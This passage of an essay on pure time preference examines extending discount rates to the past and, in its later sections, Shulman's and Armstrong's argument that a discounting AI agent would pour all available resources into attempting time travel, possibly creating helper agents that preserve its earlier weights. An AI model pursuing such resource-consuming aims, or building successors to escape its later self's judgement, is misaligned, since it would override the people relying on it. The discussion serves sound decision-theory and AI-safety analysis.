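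An exemption for grave harms is also only plausible if it still allows for the chance that a harm will never happen. Mintz-Woo defends a positive discount rate on well-being as an allowance for outcomes that an economist's model leaves out. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance of some unforeseen event that would prevent the agony in 4526. The agony then has only about an 8% chance of happening, so each lifetime of it counts for about 82,000 headaches instead of a million. This reduction applies to grave and trivial harms alike.

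Appeals to rights are also hard to apply to policies that change who will exist. As Parfit points out, large economic policies affect whom people marry and when they have children, so after three centuries there may be nobody alive who would have been born under a different policy. Suppose we use up some resource, and people several centuries later are worse off than the people who would have lived if we had conserved it. Their lives are still worth living, and they would never have existed if we had conserved the resource, so if they have a right to a better start, nobody could have fulfilled it.

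The later people might even waive their right. Parfit describes a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been fourteen when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit does not assume that everyone would react this way, so he allows that rights may provide some objection to using up the resource. But if the later people are still much better off than we are, he thinks no plausible theory gives them a right to be better off still. Their total loss could be enormous, and all of it would still be discounted even if rights were exempt from the discount rate.

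Finally, someone has to decide which harms are grave. Suppose we draw the line at suffering as bad as 100,000 headaches and keep the 1% rate for anything less. In 4526, the suffering of a person just above the line would count in full, while that of a person just below it would count for one 64-billionth as much. We should then spare one person just above the line rather than 60 billion people just below it. Lowering the discount rate gradually as harms become more serious would remove this jump, but one headache now would still outweigh 60 billion headaches in 4526.

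Many of the harms we could do to later people are fairly small. In another of Parfit's examples, somebody leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a child steps on it a hundred years later. A cut foot probably isn't a grave harm, so a 5% rate would still reduce its weight to less than a hundredth. Parfit doesn't think the delay excuses the harm. He rejects discounting for time altogether, so he doesn't need to decide how serious a harm must be to count in full.

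## Why the same rule weights the past above the present

For the child who steps on the glass, the later date is the present. If she extends the same 5% discount rate into the past, the trouble somebody avoided a century earlier by leaving the glass in the wood counts for about 132 times as much as equal trouble to her now.

### The curve before the present

If ρ is the discount rate, well-being t years ahead has a weight of 1/(1 + ρ)ᵗ. We can extend this formula to the past by using negative values of t. Last year is t = −1, so its weight is 1/(1 + ρ)⁻¹, which equals 1 + ρ. At a discount rate of 5%, well-being last year has a weight of 1.05, well-being two years ago has a weight of 1.1025, and well-being n years ago has a weight of 1.05ⁿ. The weight is 1 at present and grows without limit further into the past.

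| Discount rate | The weight doubles every | One person outweighs all 8 billion alive in 2026 if they lived in or before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | about 20,800 BC |
| 1% | 70 years | 267 BC |
| 3% | 23 years | 1254 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1558 |

At a discount rate of 5% a year, a year of good life for one farmhand in 1558 would count for more than a year of equally good life for everyone alive today.

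People can use discounted sums for a whole career without running into this, because nothing they choose between alters the past. Take the hospital that had to fund one of two programmes, with scores of 81.5 and 80.3. If the weighted total of everything before 2026 is ten billion, the full scores are 10,000,000,081.5 and 10,000,000,080.3. The first programme still leads by 1.2. Whatever weight we give the past, the same number appears on both sides and cancels. Ray, Vellodi and Wang (2017), in *Backward Discounting*, mention this as the usual reason why economists leave the past out: it is sunk, so it can't influence a decision. It also means that ordinary choices tell us nothing about how much weight a person gives to the past. (The terms stop cancelling if there is any chance of changing the past, which is the next section's subject.)

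### An endless past

Discounting at 5% makes an endless future of equally good years worth only about twenty of them, but it has the opposite effect on the past. If every past year was just as good, the last N years together are worth

1.05 + 1.05² + … + 1.05ᴺ = 21 × (1.05ᴺ − 1)

of this year. The last hundred years come to about 2,740 and the last thousand to about 3 × 10²². If the past had no beginning, the total would be infinite.

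If the past has infinite value, it no longer cancels out when we compare the totals for the hospital's two programmes. Both totals are infinite, so the programmes tie. To rank the first programme higher again, we have to remove the shared past before adding anything up.

Even if well-being always grows by a constant proportion g each year, no discount rate ρ gives an endless past and an endless future both finite totals. Earlier years had less well-being but get more weight, so the year n years ago contributes ((1 + ρ)/(1 + g))ⁿ times as much as this year. These contributions have a finite total only if g is greater than ρ, and in that case the future total is infinite. Raising the discount rate above g makes the future total finite but the past total infinite.

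Even if the total is finite because the past had a beginning, or at least a first creature able to feel anything, the earliest creatures dominate it. If some animals could feel pain 500 million years ago, a 1% rate gives their pain a weight with more than two million digits. If every year since then had contained the same amount of well-being, the first century would hold 63% of the weight of the entire past, and at 5% it would hold 99%. Discounting therefore leaves almost everything after the remotest past, not just the far future, with hardly any effect on the total.

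### Judging a life from its second half

The difficulty arises even within a single life, as Caplin and Leahy (2000) found in *The Social Discount Rate*. They asked under what conditions a person's ranking of whole lives, including the part already over, stays the same as the person gets older. They started with a life of two periods, with well-being w₁ in the first and w₂ in the second, and then extended the model to many periods.

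1. In the first period, the person ranks possible lives by w₁ + d·w₂, where d is the discount factor, and chooses the best life available.
2. In the second period, the person looks back and ranks the same lives by b·w₁ + w₂. Here b is the weight on well-being one period ago. Caplin and Leahy allow it to be more than one.
3. The two rankings agree about every pair of lives only if they trade w₁ against w₂ at the same rate. The first has weights in the ratio 1 to d and the second in the ratio b to 1, so b must equal 1/d.

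Dividing the first formula by d gives w₁/d + w₂, which is the second formula with b = 1/d. Dividing every total by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

Any other value of b can lead to regret. Suppose d is 0.5, which at a discount rate of 5% a year means the periods are about fourteen years apart. One life has 10 units of well-being in the first period and 4 in the second, and another has 6 and then 10. In the first period, the discounted totals are 12 and 11, so the person chooses the first life. In the second period, if they give the past equal weight, the totals are 14 and 16, and they wish they had chosen the other life. If they instead count the past double (b = 2), the totals are 24 and 22, and they still prefer the first life.

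Now suppose the person has 100 units of money to divide between the periods, earns no interest, and gets well-being equal to the logarithm of what they spend. The best division is then in proportion to the weights. In the first period these are 1 and 0.5, so the person spends 67 and keeps 33. Here is how they would like to have divided the money when they look back:

| Weight on the first period, seen from the second | First period | Second period |
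|---|---|---|
| 2 (the inverse of the discount factor) | 67 | 33 |
| 1 (equal weight) | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 (discounting both ways alike) | 33 | 67 |
| 0 (ignoring the past) | 0 | 100 |

Everyone in the last three rows wishes they had saved more, although nobody has broken a plan. This is retrospective inconsistency, and it is compatible with time consistency, which concerns only choices still to come. At a constant discount rate, a plan that was best at the start remains best, but the weight of a year changes once it is over.

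Discounting the past and the future at the same rate can reverse a judgement about which year matters more. Caplin and Leahy illustrate this with a factor of 0.9 per year in each direction. Judged from year 0, year 0 counts for nearly three times as much as year 10, but judged from year 10, the ratio is reversed.

To avoid all such regret, a person who discounts has to multiply past well-being by 1/d for each year that has passed. Caplin and Leahy point out that a thirty-year-old would then have to care more about an apple eaten at age three than about an apple today. At a 5% discount rate, the early apple counts for 1.05²⁷, or about 3.7 times as much. When the person is eighty, it counts for about 43 times as much as that day's apple.

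They doubt this is true of anyone. They say most people would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than have to do it this evening, and would rather have a good meal tonight than have had one ten years ago. These examples rely on readers recognising the preferences, and a later section covers the surveys.

Another of Caplin and Leahy's arguments seems stronger. Under exponential discounting, a person's impatience exactly determines how much weight they give the past, and more impatient people must give it more. Someone who discounts the future at 5% would have to value the childhood apple at 3.7 apples today, while someone with a rate of 1% would value it at only 1.3. It is very odd that people who care less about their old age should care more about their infancy. Caplin and Leahy know of nothing that would link the two in this way, and they note that we spend a good deal on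 photographs, diaries and souvenirs to preserve our memories.

They also compare forgetting with death. We discount the future partly because we may not live to enjoy it, and on their view we may discount the past because we no longer remember it. Forgetting is a reason to expect less pleasure from old memories, but a poor reason to think the original experiences mattered less, since a toothache you have forgotten hurt just as much at the time.

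One other way to avoid the regret is not to discount at all. If d is 1, its inverse is also 1, so a person gives every past and future year equal weight and never changes their mind about which life was best.

### Whose ranking counts

A believer in discounting could accept the regret, because it changes no choice and people often see things differently later. Caplin and Leahy think it matters to governments, however, because a policy that maximizes someone's discounted sum in the first period satisfies that person's first ranking at the expense of all the later ones. They call this a "dictatorship of the present", but they use the phrase differently from Chichilnisky. They mean that a person's present self overrides the judgements of the same person at later ages.

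They propose treating a person's ranking at each age as if it belonged to a separate person, and giving each some weight. Later selves care relatively more about later years, so giving their views any weight lowers the rate at which a government should discount, provided that b is less than 1/d. A small weight can remove discounting altogether. If the discount factor is 0.95 and the past is ignored, it is enough to give each future year's self one twentieth of the present self's weight.

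- Next year gets 0.95 from the present self and 0.05 from next year's self, which makes 1.
- The year after gets 0.9025 from the present self, 0.0475 from next year's self and 0.05 from its own, which also makes 1.

Every later year comes to 1 in the same way.

One twentieth is a convenient weight, but the method gives no reason to choose it over others. Giving every self equal weight seems as unfair to the young as ordinary discounting is to the old. If nobody cares about the past, year 10 then gets about 8.6 times the weight of year 0, because eleven selves care about year 10 and only one cares about year 0. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues hold a rival view, that a planner should ignore how people rank their years and look only at how well each year goes for them. Caplin and Leahy mention this view and object that it separates public choices entirely from private ones.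 But that may be an advantage if the private rankings disagree with one another merely because time has passed.

### A saver who keeps to the plan

*Dynamic Consistency and Regret* (Caliendo and Findley, 2016) calculates how large the regret could be for someone saving for retirement. The imaginary saver starts work at 25, retires at 65 and dies at 80, and knows this from the start. After-tax income is 1 unit a year during working life and 0.4 a year in retirement. Savings earn 1% a year, the saver discounts future well-being at 2% a year, and well-being is the logarithm of spending. The saver makes the best plan at 25 and follows it exactly.

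Caliendo and Findley then asked how much the saver, on reaching 65, would like to have saved with full control over the past. The answer depends on the weight of the past. Solving their equations with these figures gives the following amounts, measured in years of working income:

| How the saver weights past years at 65 | Wished-for savings at 65 | Multiple of actual savings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising 2% for each year back | 4.0 | 1 |
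| Equal to the present | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Falling 2% for each year back | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| No weight at all | 49.2 | 12.3 |

In the first row, the saver has exactly the savings they wish for. With equal weight, they wish they had saved about twice as much, and with the same discounting in both directions, about three times as much. Caliendo and Findley prefer this third case. In the last row, the saver wishes they had spent nothing for forty years, which suggests that hardly anyone ignores the past entirely.

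The multiples are sensitive to the assumptions. If we raise only the forward rate, to 5%, the saver borrows against the pension and reaches 65 about 1.4 years' income in debt, so "three times as much" no longer means anything. The model also doesn't measure how many real people regret their savings because of the way they discount. Caliendo and Findley show only that regret doesn't prove that somebody failed to keep to a plan, although many economists had assumed it does. (When they let the saver choose a retirement age, the regret grows, because the saver also wishes they could have afforded to retire earlier.) In the same model, someone who discounted neither the future nor the past would reach 65 with about 9.4 years' income saved and no regrets.

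People who discount the past as well as the future may foresee this kind of regret and want to allow for it. If they do, their discount rate is no longer constant, so they are no longer discounting exponentially. Ray and colleagues describe a thirty-year-old who cares about how she ranks her life now and how she will rank it at seventy. Suppose each self discounts at 2% in both directions and she gives the two equal weight. Seen from thirty, her combined discount rate is about 0.76% for the year just ahead. It falls to zero at fifty and is about −0.76% just before seventy, which means that she gives later years more weight than earlier ones there.

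### Where the past counts without a time machine

The weight given to the past can affect a choice whenever somebody will look back on a period that isn't over yet. Ray and colleagues give the example of an agent who manages your money for some years, pays you an income from it, and will need a letter of recommendation at the end. The agent has a reason to save the best payments for last if you give more weight to recent years, but to make them first if you give more weight to earlier years, as exponential discounting does. At a discount rate of 5% over ten years, a good first year would earn about 1.55 times as much credit as an equally good tenth.

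In other cases we judge people in the past or act on their behalf. According to Giving What We Can's *Was Tutankhamun a billion times more important than you?* (2013), a pure time preference of 1% a year, applied consistently to the past, would make Tutankhamun more important than all 7 billion people alive in 2013. The post draws on a report about how charities should value future gains in health. The philosopher Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can, helped to write the report and also discusses Tutankhamun in *The Precipice* (2020).

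The claim holds by a wide margin. Tutankhamun died in about 1323 BC, and over the 3,335 years to 2013, a 1% rate gives him about 258 trillion times the weight of a person alive in 2013. That is some 37,000 times the weight of the whole 2013 population. On the scale we used earlier, where a lifetime of agony is as bad as a million headaches, one of his headaches would outweigh 258 million lifetimes of agony in 2013. Any rate above about 0.68% gives him more weight than everyone alive in 2013 combined. At the 0.1% rate in Stern's review, he counts as much as 28 people, which is less ridiculous but still hard to defend.

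Someone who uses delay-based weights can avoid giving the pharaoh extra weight by applying the rule only to the future. But if 1% is the right rate for everyone, an adviser at the pharaoh's court would still have been right to prefer saving him to saving any 7 billion people in 2013, and we would be right to disagree. A defender of the rule then has to explain how both judgments about the same lives can be correct.

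Exponential discounting also favours earlier-born people among those alive today. The Crooked Timber blog post *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that different generations are alive at the same time. At 3% a year, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime well-being of people over fifty counts for about twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. Suppose a treatment will give everyone one extra good year at the age of seventy. A fifty-year-old will get that year in 20 years, and their 25-year-old child will get it 25 years later. A policy-maker who discounts at 3% therefore values the parent's extra year at 2.1 times the child's.

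The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that we can already see how little we care about our ancestors. Although we would need a time machine to give somebody long dead a better experience, we can still give them more of what they wanted. If they wanted people to remember and revere them, we can do that today, but we do rather little of it.

Whether discounting makes these wishes enormously important depends on when we think the benefit occurs. Tutankhamun presumably wanted his tomb to stay shut, and archaeologists opened it in 1922. Suppose this was as bad for him as one headache. If the harm occurred during his lifetime, because that is when he had the wish, a 1% discount rate makes it outweigh about 100 million lifetimes of agony in 1922. If it occurred in 1922, when the wish failed, it counts as much as one headache that year. If well-being consists only of experiences, opening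 the tomb did him no harm. The example is therefore a problem mainly for people who combine pure time preference with the view that events after a person's death can benefit them during their lifetime.

Hanson also argues, in *Ancestor Worship is Efficient* on the blog Overcoming Bias, that people could leave funds to grow for centuries on condition that their descendants carry out certain wishes. Unless somebody stole them, such funds would eventually dominate the world economy and push interest rates down, so economists would give far less weight to the preferences of distant ancestors. In practice the law refuses to enforce many of these arrangements. The common-law rule against perpetuities, for example, limits how long a will can control property. In this argument the influence of the dead comes from interest and shrinks as their savings grow, whereas under pure time preference the weight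 on Tutankhamun's well-being stays the same however much anyone has saved.

The same difference matters when courts or governments compensate people for old wrongs. In *Discounting and Restitution*, Cowen (1997) considers settlers who stole a billion dollars' worth of resources from natives two hundred years ago. He assumes that everyone agrees the theft was unjust and knows who the heirs are, which leaves only the question of how much to pay them. The debt compounds just as the deaths did in the earlier table, so even after removing inflation the heirs are owed $7.3 billion at 1% a year, $369.4 billion at 3% and $17.3 trillion at 5%.

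Cowen quotes an estimate by James Marketti that used a rate of 6% and put the sum due for American slavery at over $53 trillion in 1983 dollars. Actual awards have been far smaller. For example, the American government paid a baseline of $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American it had interned during the Second World War.

Cowen doubts that either of two natural standards justifies compounding the full sum at market rates. The first tries to measure the original victims' loss and adds something for the wait. If a thief robs you and repays you twenty years later, your impatience is a reason to add interest. But nobody has waited two hundred years. The victims are dead, and market rates don't measure how much the dead mind waiting. If we count only the living heirs' impatience, they have been waiting only since they were born. Cowen notes that this has strange results. If a victim dies the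 day before the award and leaves everything to an infant daughter, she gets almost no interest, but if the victim had died one day later, she would have inherited sixty years of it.

Economists have suggested to him that we could add up each generation's impatience, since each waited in turn. He replies that this measures the wrong thing, because the earlier generations were waiting for payments to themselves, and the only payment on offer goes to the people alive now.

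The second standard gives the heirs whatever they would have had without the theft. It applies the return on capital, rather than a rate based on anyone's impatience, but only to wealth that the victims' families would have saved and passed on. Suppose they would have spent 90% of the billion dollars and invested the rest at 3%. If every generation had left the investment untouched, the heirs would now have about $37 billion, a tenth of the claim at full compounding. If each generation had spent half the return, they would have about $2 billion, and if each had spent the whole return, $100 million. The award depends mostly on guesses about how much people would have saved over two centuries.

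None of these sums requires pure time preference. Someone who gives well-being in 1826 and 2026 the same weight can still think that the heirs should receive what a stolen farm would have earned. A pure time preference of 5% a year would make a family's hunger in 1826 about 17,300 times as important as equal hunger today, even if the heirs had lost nothing by it. The writers on restitution whom Cowen cites took their rates from interest and economic growth, so they didn't need to believe that the earlier hunger mattered more.

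## Why a tiny chance of changing the past can dominate every other aim

A family's hunger in 1826 can count 17,300 times as much as equal hunger today, but this extra weight affects no decision as long as nobody can change the past. Someone who sees even a tiny chance of changing it has to multiply that chance by the weight. At a constant discount rate, the weight grows exponentially with distance into the past, so it eventually outweighs almost any doubt about time travel.

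Carl Shulman argued that an artificial intelligence with a discount rate of 5% a year would have a nearly infinite incentive to spend every available resource on attempting time travel. It might, for example, search for a wormhole (a hypothetical tunnel through space and time) with its far end in the past. Shulman made the argument to Yudkowsky, who reported it in his 2008 post and believed it was new.

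Stuart Armstrong, who works on the safety of artificial intelligence, later gave a version with more numbers. He asked his readers how likely they thought it was that time travel is possible, and took 0.1% as an example. His agent discounts at 10% a year, counting from the moment it starts running. After about 70 years, a benefit has roughly a thousandth of the weight it would have had at the start. A one-in-a-thousand chance of going back to deliver it then is worth as much as delivering it now for certain, and from about that time on the agent does best by searching for a time machine. (The crossover comes after about 66 years if we multiply the weight by 0.9 each year, and about 72 if we divide by 1.1.)

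Armstrong notes that some proposed designs discount far more steeply, by 90% a second or more, to keep the totals finite or make the agent short-sighted. At 90% a second, the same agent would turn to time travel after three seconds.

### How far back is far enough

Suppose an agent can either provide a benefit now for certain or attempt to provide an equal benefit T years ago, with a chance p of succeeding. If r is the discount rate, the past benefit has a weight of (1 + r)ᵀ. The expected value of an option is the total of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. The attempt therefore has an expected value of p × (1 + r)ᵀ, against 1 for the certain benefit, and it wins when

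(1 + r)ᵀ > 1/p, or equivalently T > ln(1/p)/ln(1 + r)

The table shows how many years ago the benefit has to be:

| Chance of success | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6,911 | 694 | 142 |
| One in a billion | 20,734 | 2,083 | 425 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 230,374 | 23,141 | 4,719 |

Bruno died 426 years before 2026. At 5%, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving him narrowly beats saving one person in 2026 for certain.

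Because of the logarithm, even enormous doubts add little to the distance. When a reader objected that 0.1% was hundreds of powers of ten too high, Armstrong replied that the shrinking weights would eventually make up the difference. He guessed that a hundred powers of ten might take an extra 10,000 years, but at his 10% rate they take about 2,400.

A past benefit can also outweigh much more than one equal benefit now. If we divide value by 1.05 for each year of delay, an endless future of the best possible years is worth 21 such years now. A chance of adding one such year to the past outweighs that whole future if the added year is only 62 years further back than the table requires. Even a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of giving one person a single perfect day 5,400 years ago outweighs an endless perfect future for 8 billion people.

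If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, its beginning has a weight with about 292 million digits. The agent would therefore prefer any chance above roughly 10 to the power of −292,000,000 of delivering a benefit then to an equal benefit now. Nobody existed then to receive it, so the agent would also have to send someone back. If the agent can only help creatures that were already alive, and the first that could feel pain lived 500 million years ago, the threshold is still only about 10 to the power of −10,600,000.

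So far the chance of success has been the same for every destination. If earlier dates are harder to reach, an agent with a 5% discount rate should still go a year further back unless doing so reduces that chance by at least 4.76%. It should prefer a journey of 5,000 years to one of 5,014 only if the longer journey is at most about half as likely to succeed, and it's hard to think of a physical reason why that would be so. The agent should therefore aim for the earliest date it has any hope of reaching. If the past had no beginning, there would be no best destination, because an earlier one would always be better.

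### Weights that begin with the agent

Armstrong's agent behaves normally at first because its weights begin on the day it starts running. Nothing earlier matters to it, so T can't exceed its age. Suppose we start such an agent in 2026 with a 5% discount rate. If it puts the chance of changing the past at one in a thousand, it will turn to time travel in 2168. At one in a billion it will wait until 2451, and at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ until 6745. An agent whose weights keep rising before its own start has no reason to wait, because it can already aim for any point in the past.

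The change in 2168 was part of the agent's best plan from the beginning, though it might look like a malfunction to an onlooker. Judged from the first day at Armstrong's rate of 10%, a benefit in year 100 has a weight of about 0.00007. A 0.1% chance of delivering it on the first day instead is worth 0.001, about fourteen times as much. The agent on its first day therefore wants its hundred-year-old self to search, and the hundred-year-old self agrees. Armstrong points out that this is time-consistent.

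An agent that resets its discounting at each new present and ignores the past would have no reason to try to change it. In year 100, the current year would have full weight again and the first day would have none. (Armstrong's own remedy also involves reducing the weight of the past.) But this agent would not follow the plan its earlier self would have made. On the first day it wanted the resources of year 100 to go into the search for a way back, and when year 100 comes it spends them on something else.

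This is odd, because a constant discount rate is supposed to prevent such reversals. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter consider agents whose way of discounting changes with age, and the re-weighting agent is one of these. Its weights for year 100 and later keep the same proportions at every age up to 100, so it sticks to its plans for those years. Its weight for each earlier year drops to zero once that year is over. This makes no difference while the agent can't affect the past, but if a time machine let it do so, its younger and older selves would disagree about what to do.

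The younger self could foresee this and try to get around it, perhaps by building a second machine that would keep the first day's weights and carry on the search later. Armstrong raises a similar worry that agents that have stopped caring about the past could still create helpers to research time travel and bring resources back from the future to the present.

### Is there really any chance?

The objection that time travel is impossible defeats this argument only if its probability is exactly zero, since zero times any weight is zero. The argument still holds if the probability is just so small that we round it to zero.

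Physicists haven't ruled out changing the past. In 1949 the logician Kurt Gödel found a solution to Einstein's equations that describes a rotating universe in which a traveller could return to their own past. Our universe doesn't seem to rotate like this, and Stephen Hawking conjectured in 1992 that the laws of physics forbid such journeys. But nobody has proved his conjecture, and Awad (2026) remarks in *Why the Future Isn't Trading* that a proof would need a complete theory of quantum gravity. If we apply a discount rate of 5% a year back to the beginning of the universe, changing the past dominates our other aims unless we are almost certain to fail. Written as a decimal, the confidence required would have about 292 million nines, which is far more than people can justify given how often they make mistakes even in simple arithmetic.

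A more specific objection is that the time machines physicists have proposed would allow journeys only to dates after the machine was built, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* (2013). An agent that built one in 2026 could never use it to reach 1600. This may be why Shulman mentioned hunting for wormholes, since a natural one might already have an end in the past. The restriction would also ruin the plan of Armstrong's agent, which would begin its search after seventy years, when it should have built the machine on its first day. If all time machines work like this and there are no natural ones, the weight of the distant past is irrelevant. But we would need to be almost impossibly certain of both before the distant past stopped dominating the calculation.

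Other critics accept that time travel might be possible but say the formula should use the probability that this agent's effort makes the difference, rather than Armstrong's 0.1%. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible and, if it is, a one-in-a-million chance that a year's research leads to a discovery nobody would otherwise make. The combined probability is one in a billion, which at a 5% discount rate raises the required distance into the past from 142 years to 425. This increase matters little to an agent that can aim for any date in the past.

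This objection does affect how the agent should try to change the past. A traveller who leaves in 2900 can help somebody in 1600 just as early as one who leaves in 2100, so the agent needn't hurry. It only has to raise the chance that somebody eventually succeeds, and the best way to do that may be to educate physicists, prevent wars and keep civilisation going for another million years. The agent could therefore protect the far future very carefully as a means of reaching the past, even though it gives that future almost no weight. Its ordinary aims would matter only when two options gave the same chance of a successful journey. If funding one hospital programme rather than another raised that chance by even 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent would fund it, however much worse it was for the patients.

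### Reasons to travel without discounting

Some readers replied to Armstrong and Yudkowsky that anyone would want a time machine. Someone who weights every year equally would gladly take medicine or savings to an earlier century, because more people could then enjoy the growing benefits. £1 invested at 5% a year from 1600 to 2026 would grow to just over £1 billion, and a 5% discount rate multiplies the weight of a benefit in 1600 by the same factor. Searching for a time machine is therefore not in itself a sign of bad values.

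We can separate the two motives by removing the later effects. Suppose a hermit has a headache on the last day of his life in 1600, and curing it would change nothing afterwards. An agent that doesn't discount would value the cure as much as curing one headache in 2026, while an agent with a 5% discount rate would value it as much as curing a billion headaches in 2026. Growth is also limited, because a fund can't keep growing once it owns everything, but the weight keeps rising with each earlier year.

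### One history or several

Even with a working time machine, a traveller might be unable to improve on what happened. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, the philosopher David Lewis (1976) defended the possibility of time travel but denied that anyone could use it to change the past. In his example, Tim travels back to the 1920s to shoot his grandfather, who died in bed in 1957. Tim has a good rifle, plenty of practice and an easy target, so in the ordinary sense he can do it. But there is only one 1921, and Grandfather survived it, so Tim must fail for some commonplace reason, such as a sudden noise or a loss of nerve.

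If Lewis is right that there is only one history, no traveller will ever save Bruno, because he burned in 1600. Nor can a traveller provide any other benefit that we know nobody received. But Lewis thought a traveller could still affect the past by helping to cause what actually happened. Perhaps the hermit's headache went away because a traveller gave him a pill. We have no records of most of what happened to most people, so a discounting agent would still have an enormous number of obscure cases to pursue after giving up on the famous ones.

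Lewis points out that we can't change even the future, in the sense of making an event go one way and then another. We can only make things different from how they would have been without us, and a traveller can do that in the past too. So the agent can't justify staying at home by saying that the hermit either got his pill in 1600 or he didn't, since the same reasoning would excuse us from helping anyone tomorrow.

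The philosopher Paul Horwich argued that even consistent time travel is very unlikely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that people who kept going back to kill their younger selves would keep failing, because their guns jammed or they slipped on banana skins, and that we should not expect so many unexplained coincidences. His critics dispute both steps, and an agent that only tried to help people in ways history doesn't record wouldn't need the coincidences. The encyclopedia compares the improbability to a fair coin landing heads a thousand times in a row. Taken literally, that is a chance of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and at a 5% annual discount rate, a benefit 14,207 years ago would have enough extra weight to offset it.

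History might also branch. In Lewis's version of this story, a second branch splits off when Tim arrives, and he kills Grandfather there while Grandfather lives on in the first. Both branches exist and nobody changes anything. A traveller could save a man called Giordano Bruno in a new branch, but the Bruno in our history would still have burned. An agent that cared only about its own branch would see no point in this. Branching strengthens the argument for an agent that cared about well-being wherever it occurred, because that agent would give a rescue in 1600 the full weight that discounting assigns to that date, and our records would no longer limit whom it could help.

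### Why nobody has emptied the banks

In *Is time travel impossible?*, the economist Marc Reinganum (1986) offers financial evidence against cheap time travel. A traveller who puts $100 in a savings account in 1985 at 10% a year will have $194.87 by 1992. The traveller can jump to 1992, collect the money and deposit it back in 1985, as often as they like. Other travellers would do the same, and their competition would drive interest rates to zero. This would happen even if nobody built a time machine for another 500 years, because those travellers could still visit our banks. Since interest rates are positive, Reinganum concludes that nobody will ever invent an inexpensive time machine.

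His argument assumes that travel costs nothing and that many people can do it. He concedes that a lone traveller might leave rates above zero to keep making money. Awad therefore looks at prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. A traveller who knew that an earthquake was coming would have no reason to stop buying before the price reached $1, because the price can't influence the earthquake. Awad reports that none of the hundreds of thousands of settled contracts has behaved this way.

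The missing trades are some evidence against travellers who want money, have plenty to trade with and can reach our markets. They don't count against branching histories, as Awad accepts, or against machines that can't reach dates before their own creation. They also have little bearing on a traveller with a 5% discount rate on well-being, who would have no reason to stop in the 1980s on the way to something much earlier. Even if the missing trades made successful time travel a trillion times less likely than we had thought, placing the benefit another 566 years back would make up for it.

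### Recklessness and timidity

Apart from the time machine, this case resembles Pascal's Mugging. In Kosonen's (2022) version, from *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a stranger asks you for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. You probably don't believe him. But if there is any chance that he can deliver whatever he promises, and more happy days are always proportionally better, he can raise the offer until paying him has the higher expected value. The case goes back to informal discussions that included Yudkowsky, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version in 2009.

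The stranger has to promise something enormous, and we might reasonably trust him less the more he promises. The discounting agent can be swayed without such a promise, because its own weights give enormous value to curing even a single headache if it happened long enough ago.

Refusing both bets has its own problem, as Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks too good to refuse. But after 50,000 of them, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting your 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you will almost certainly die at once.

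Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has to accept one of three things:

- Recklessness, which other writers call fanaticism: however good a certain benefit is, some large enough benefit is better even at an arbitrarily small probability.
- Timidity: at some point, no increase in the benefit, however vast, can make up for a very slight drop in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

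We can make the devil's offer to a discounting agent without increasing the benefit. The agent begins with a certain cure for one headache today. In each trade, the cure moves one year further into the past and its probability falls by 0.1% of its current value. At a discount rate of 5% a year, each trade raises the expected value by about 4.9%, so the agent accepts, though an agent that gave every year the same weight would refuse the first trade. After 50,000 trades, the discounting agent has given up a certain cure for less than one chance in 10²¹ of curing an equally bad headache 50,000 years ago, and it values its new position about 10¹⁰³⁸ times as highly as the old one.

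Beckstead and Thomas point out that if we rank options by expected value, recklessness follows from having no upper limit on how valuable a benefit can be. We could avoid it by setting a limit, but then we would have to accept timidity. A limit on the total value of all history would also make today's decisions depend on the remote past. If the ancients' well-being had already brought the total close to the limit, nothing we did would add much, so the hospital would need to know how well the ancients lived before it could judge a risky new treatment. Beckstead and Thomas consider this dependence on distant events we can't affect a serious drawback of timidity.

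A limit doesn't always stop the past from dominating, either. If there is a ceiling on how good any year can be, Armstrong's agent already has such a limit, because its weights never exceed 1 and shrink from its first day onwards. Yet at a 5% discount rate, once the agent is 4,720 years old, it prefers a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of going back to produce a benefit on that first day to producing an equal benefit in the present, because the present then has so little weight. Beckstead and Thomas warn more generally that timid theories still recommend some long shots.

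Another approach is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion. This wouldn't rule out Armstrong's 0.1%, which is far above that threshold and about the chance of tossing ten heads in a row. Agents who ignore small probabilities also risk accepting a series of trades that leaves them certain to lose, which Kosonen considers a difficult challenge for the approach.

We might instead question the use of expected value itself. A common defence is that it gives the best results in the long run, because good and bad luck average out. But if a trillion agents each had a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of reaching the past, the chance that even one of them succeeded would be about 10⁻⁸⁸, so all their efforts would almost certainly be wasted. The other main defence is a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality maximizes expected utility. Kosonen notes that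 the standard axioms require utility to have a limit, so they give an agent with unlimited utility no reason to maximize its expected value.

### The end of the universe

One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether an agent that doesn't discount would be any better. The universe will probably become too cold for life eventually, so such an agent might devote all its resources to trying to escape. Perhaps discounting protects us from such obsessions.

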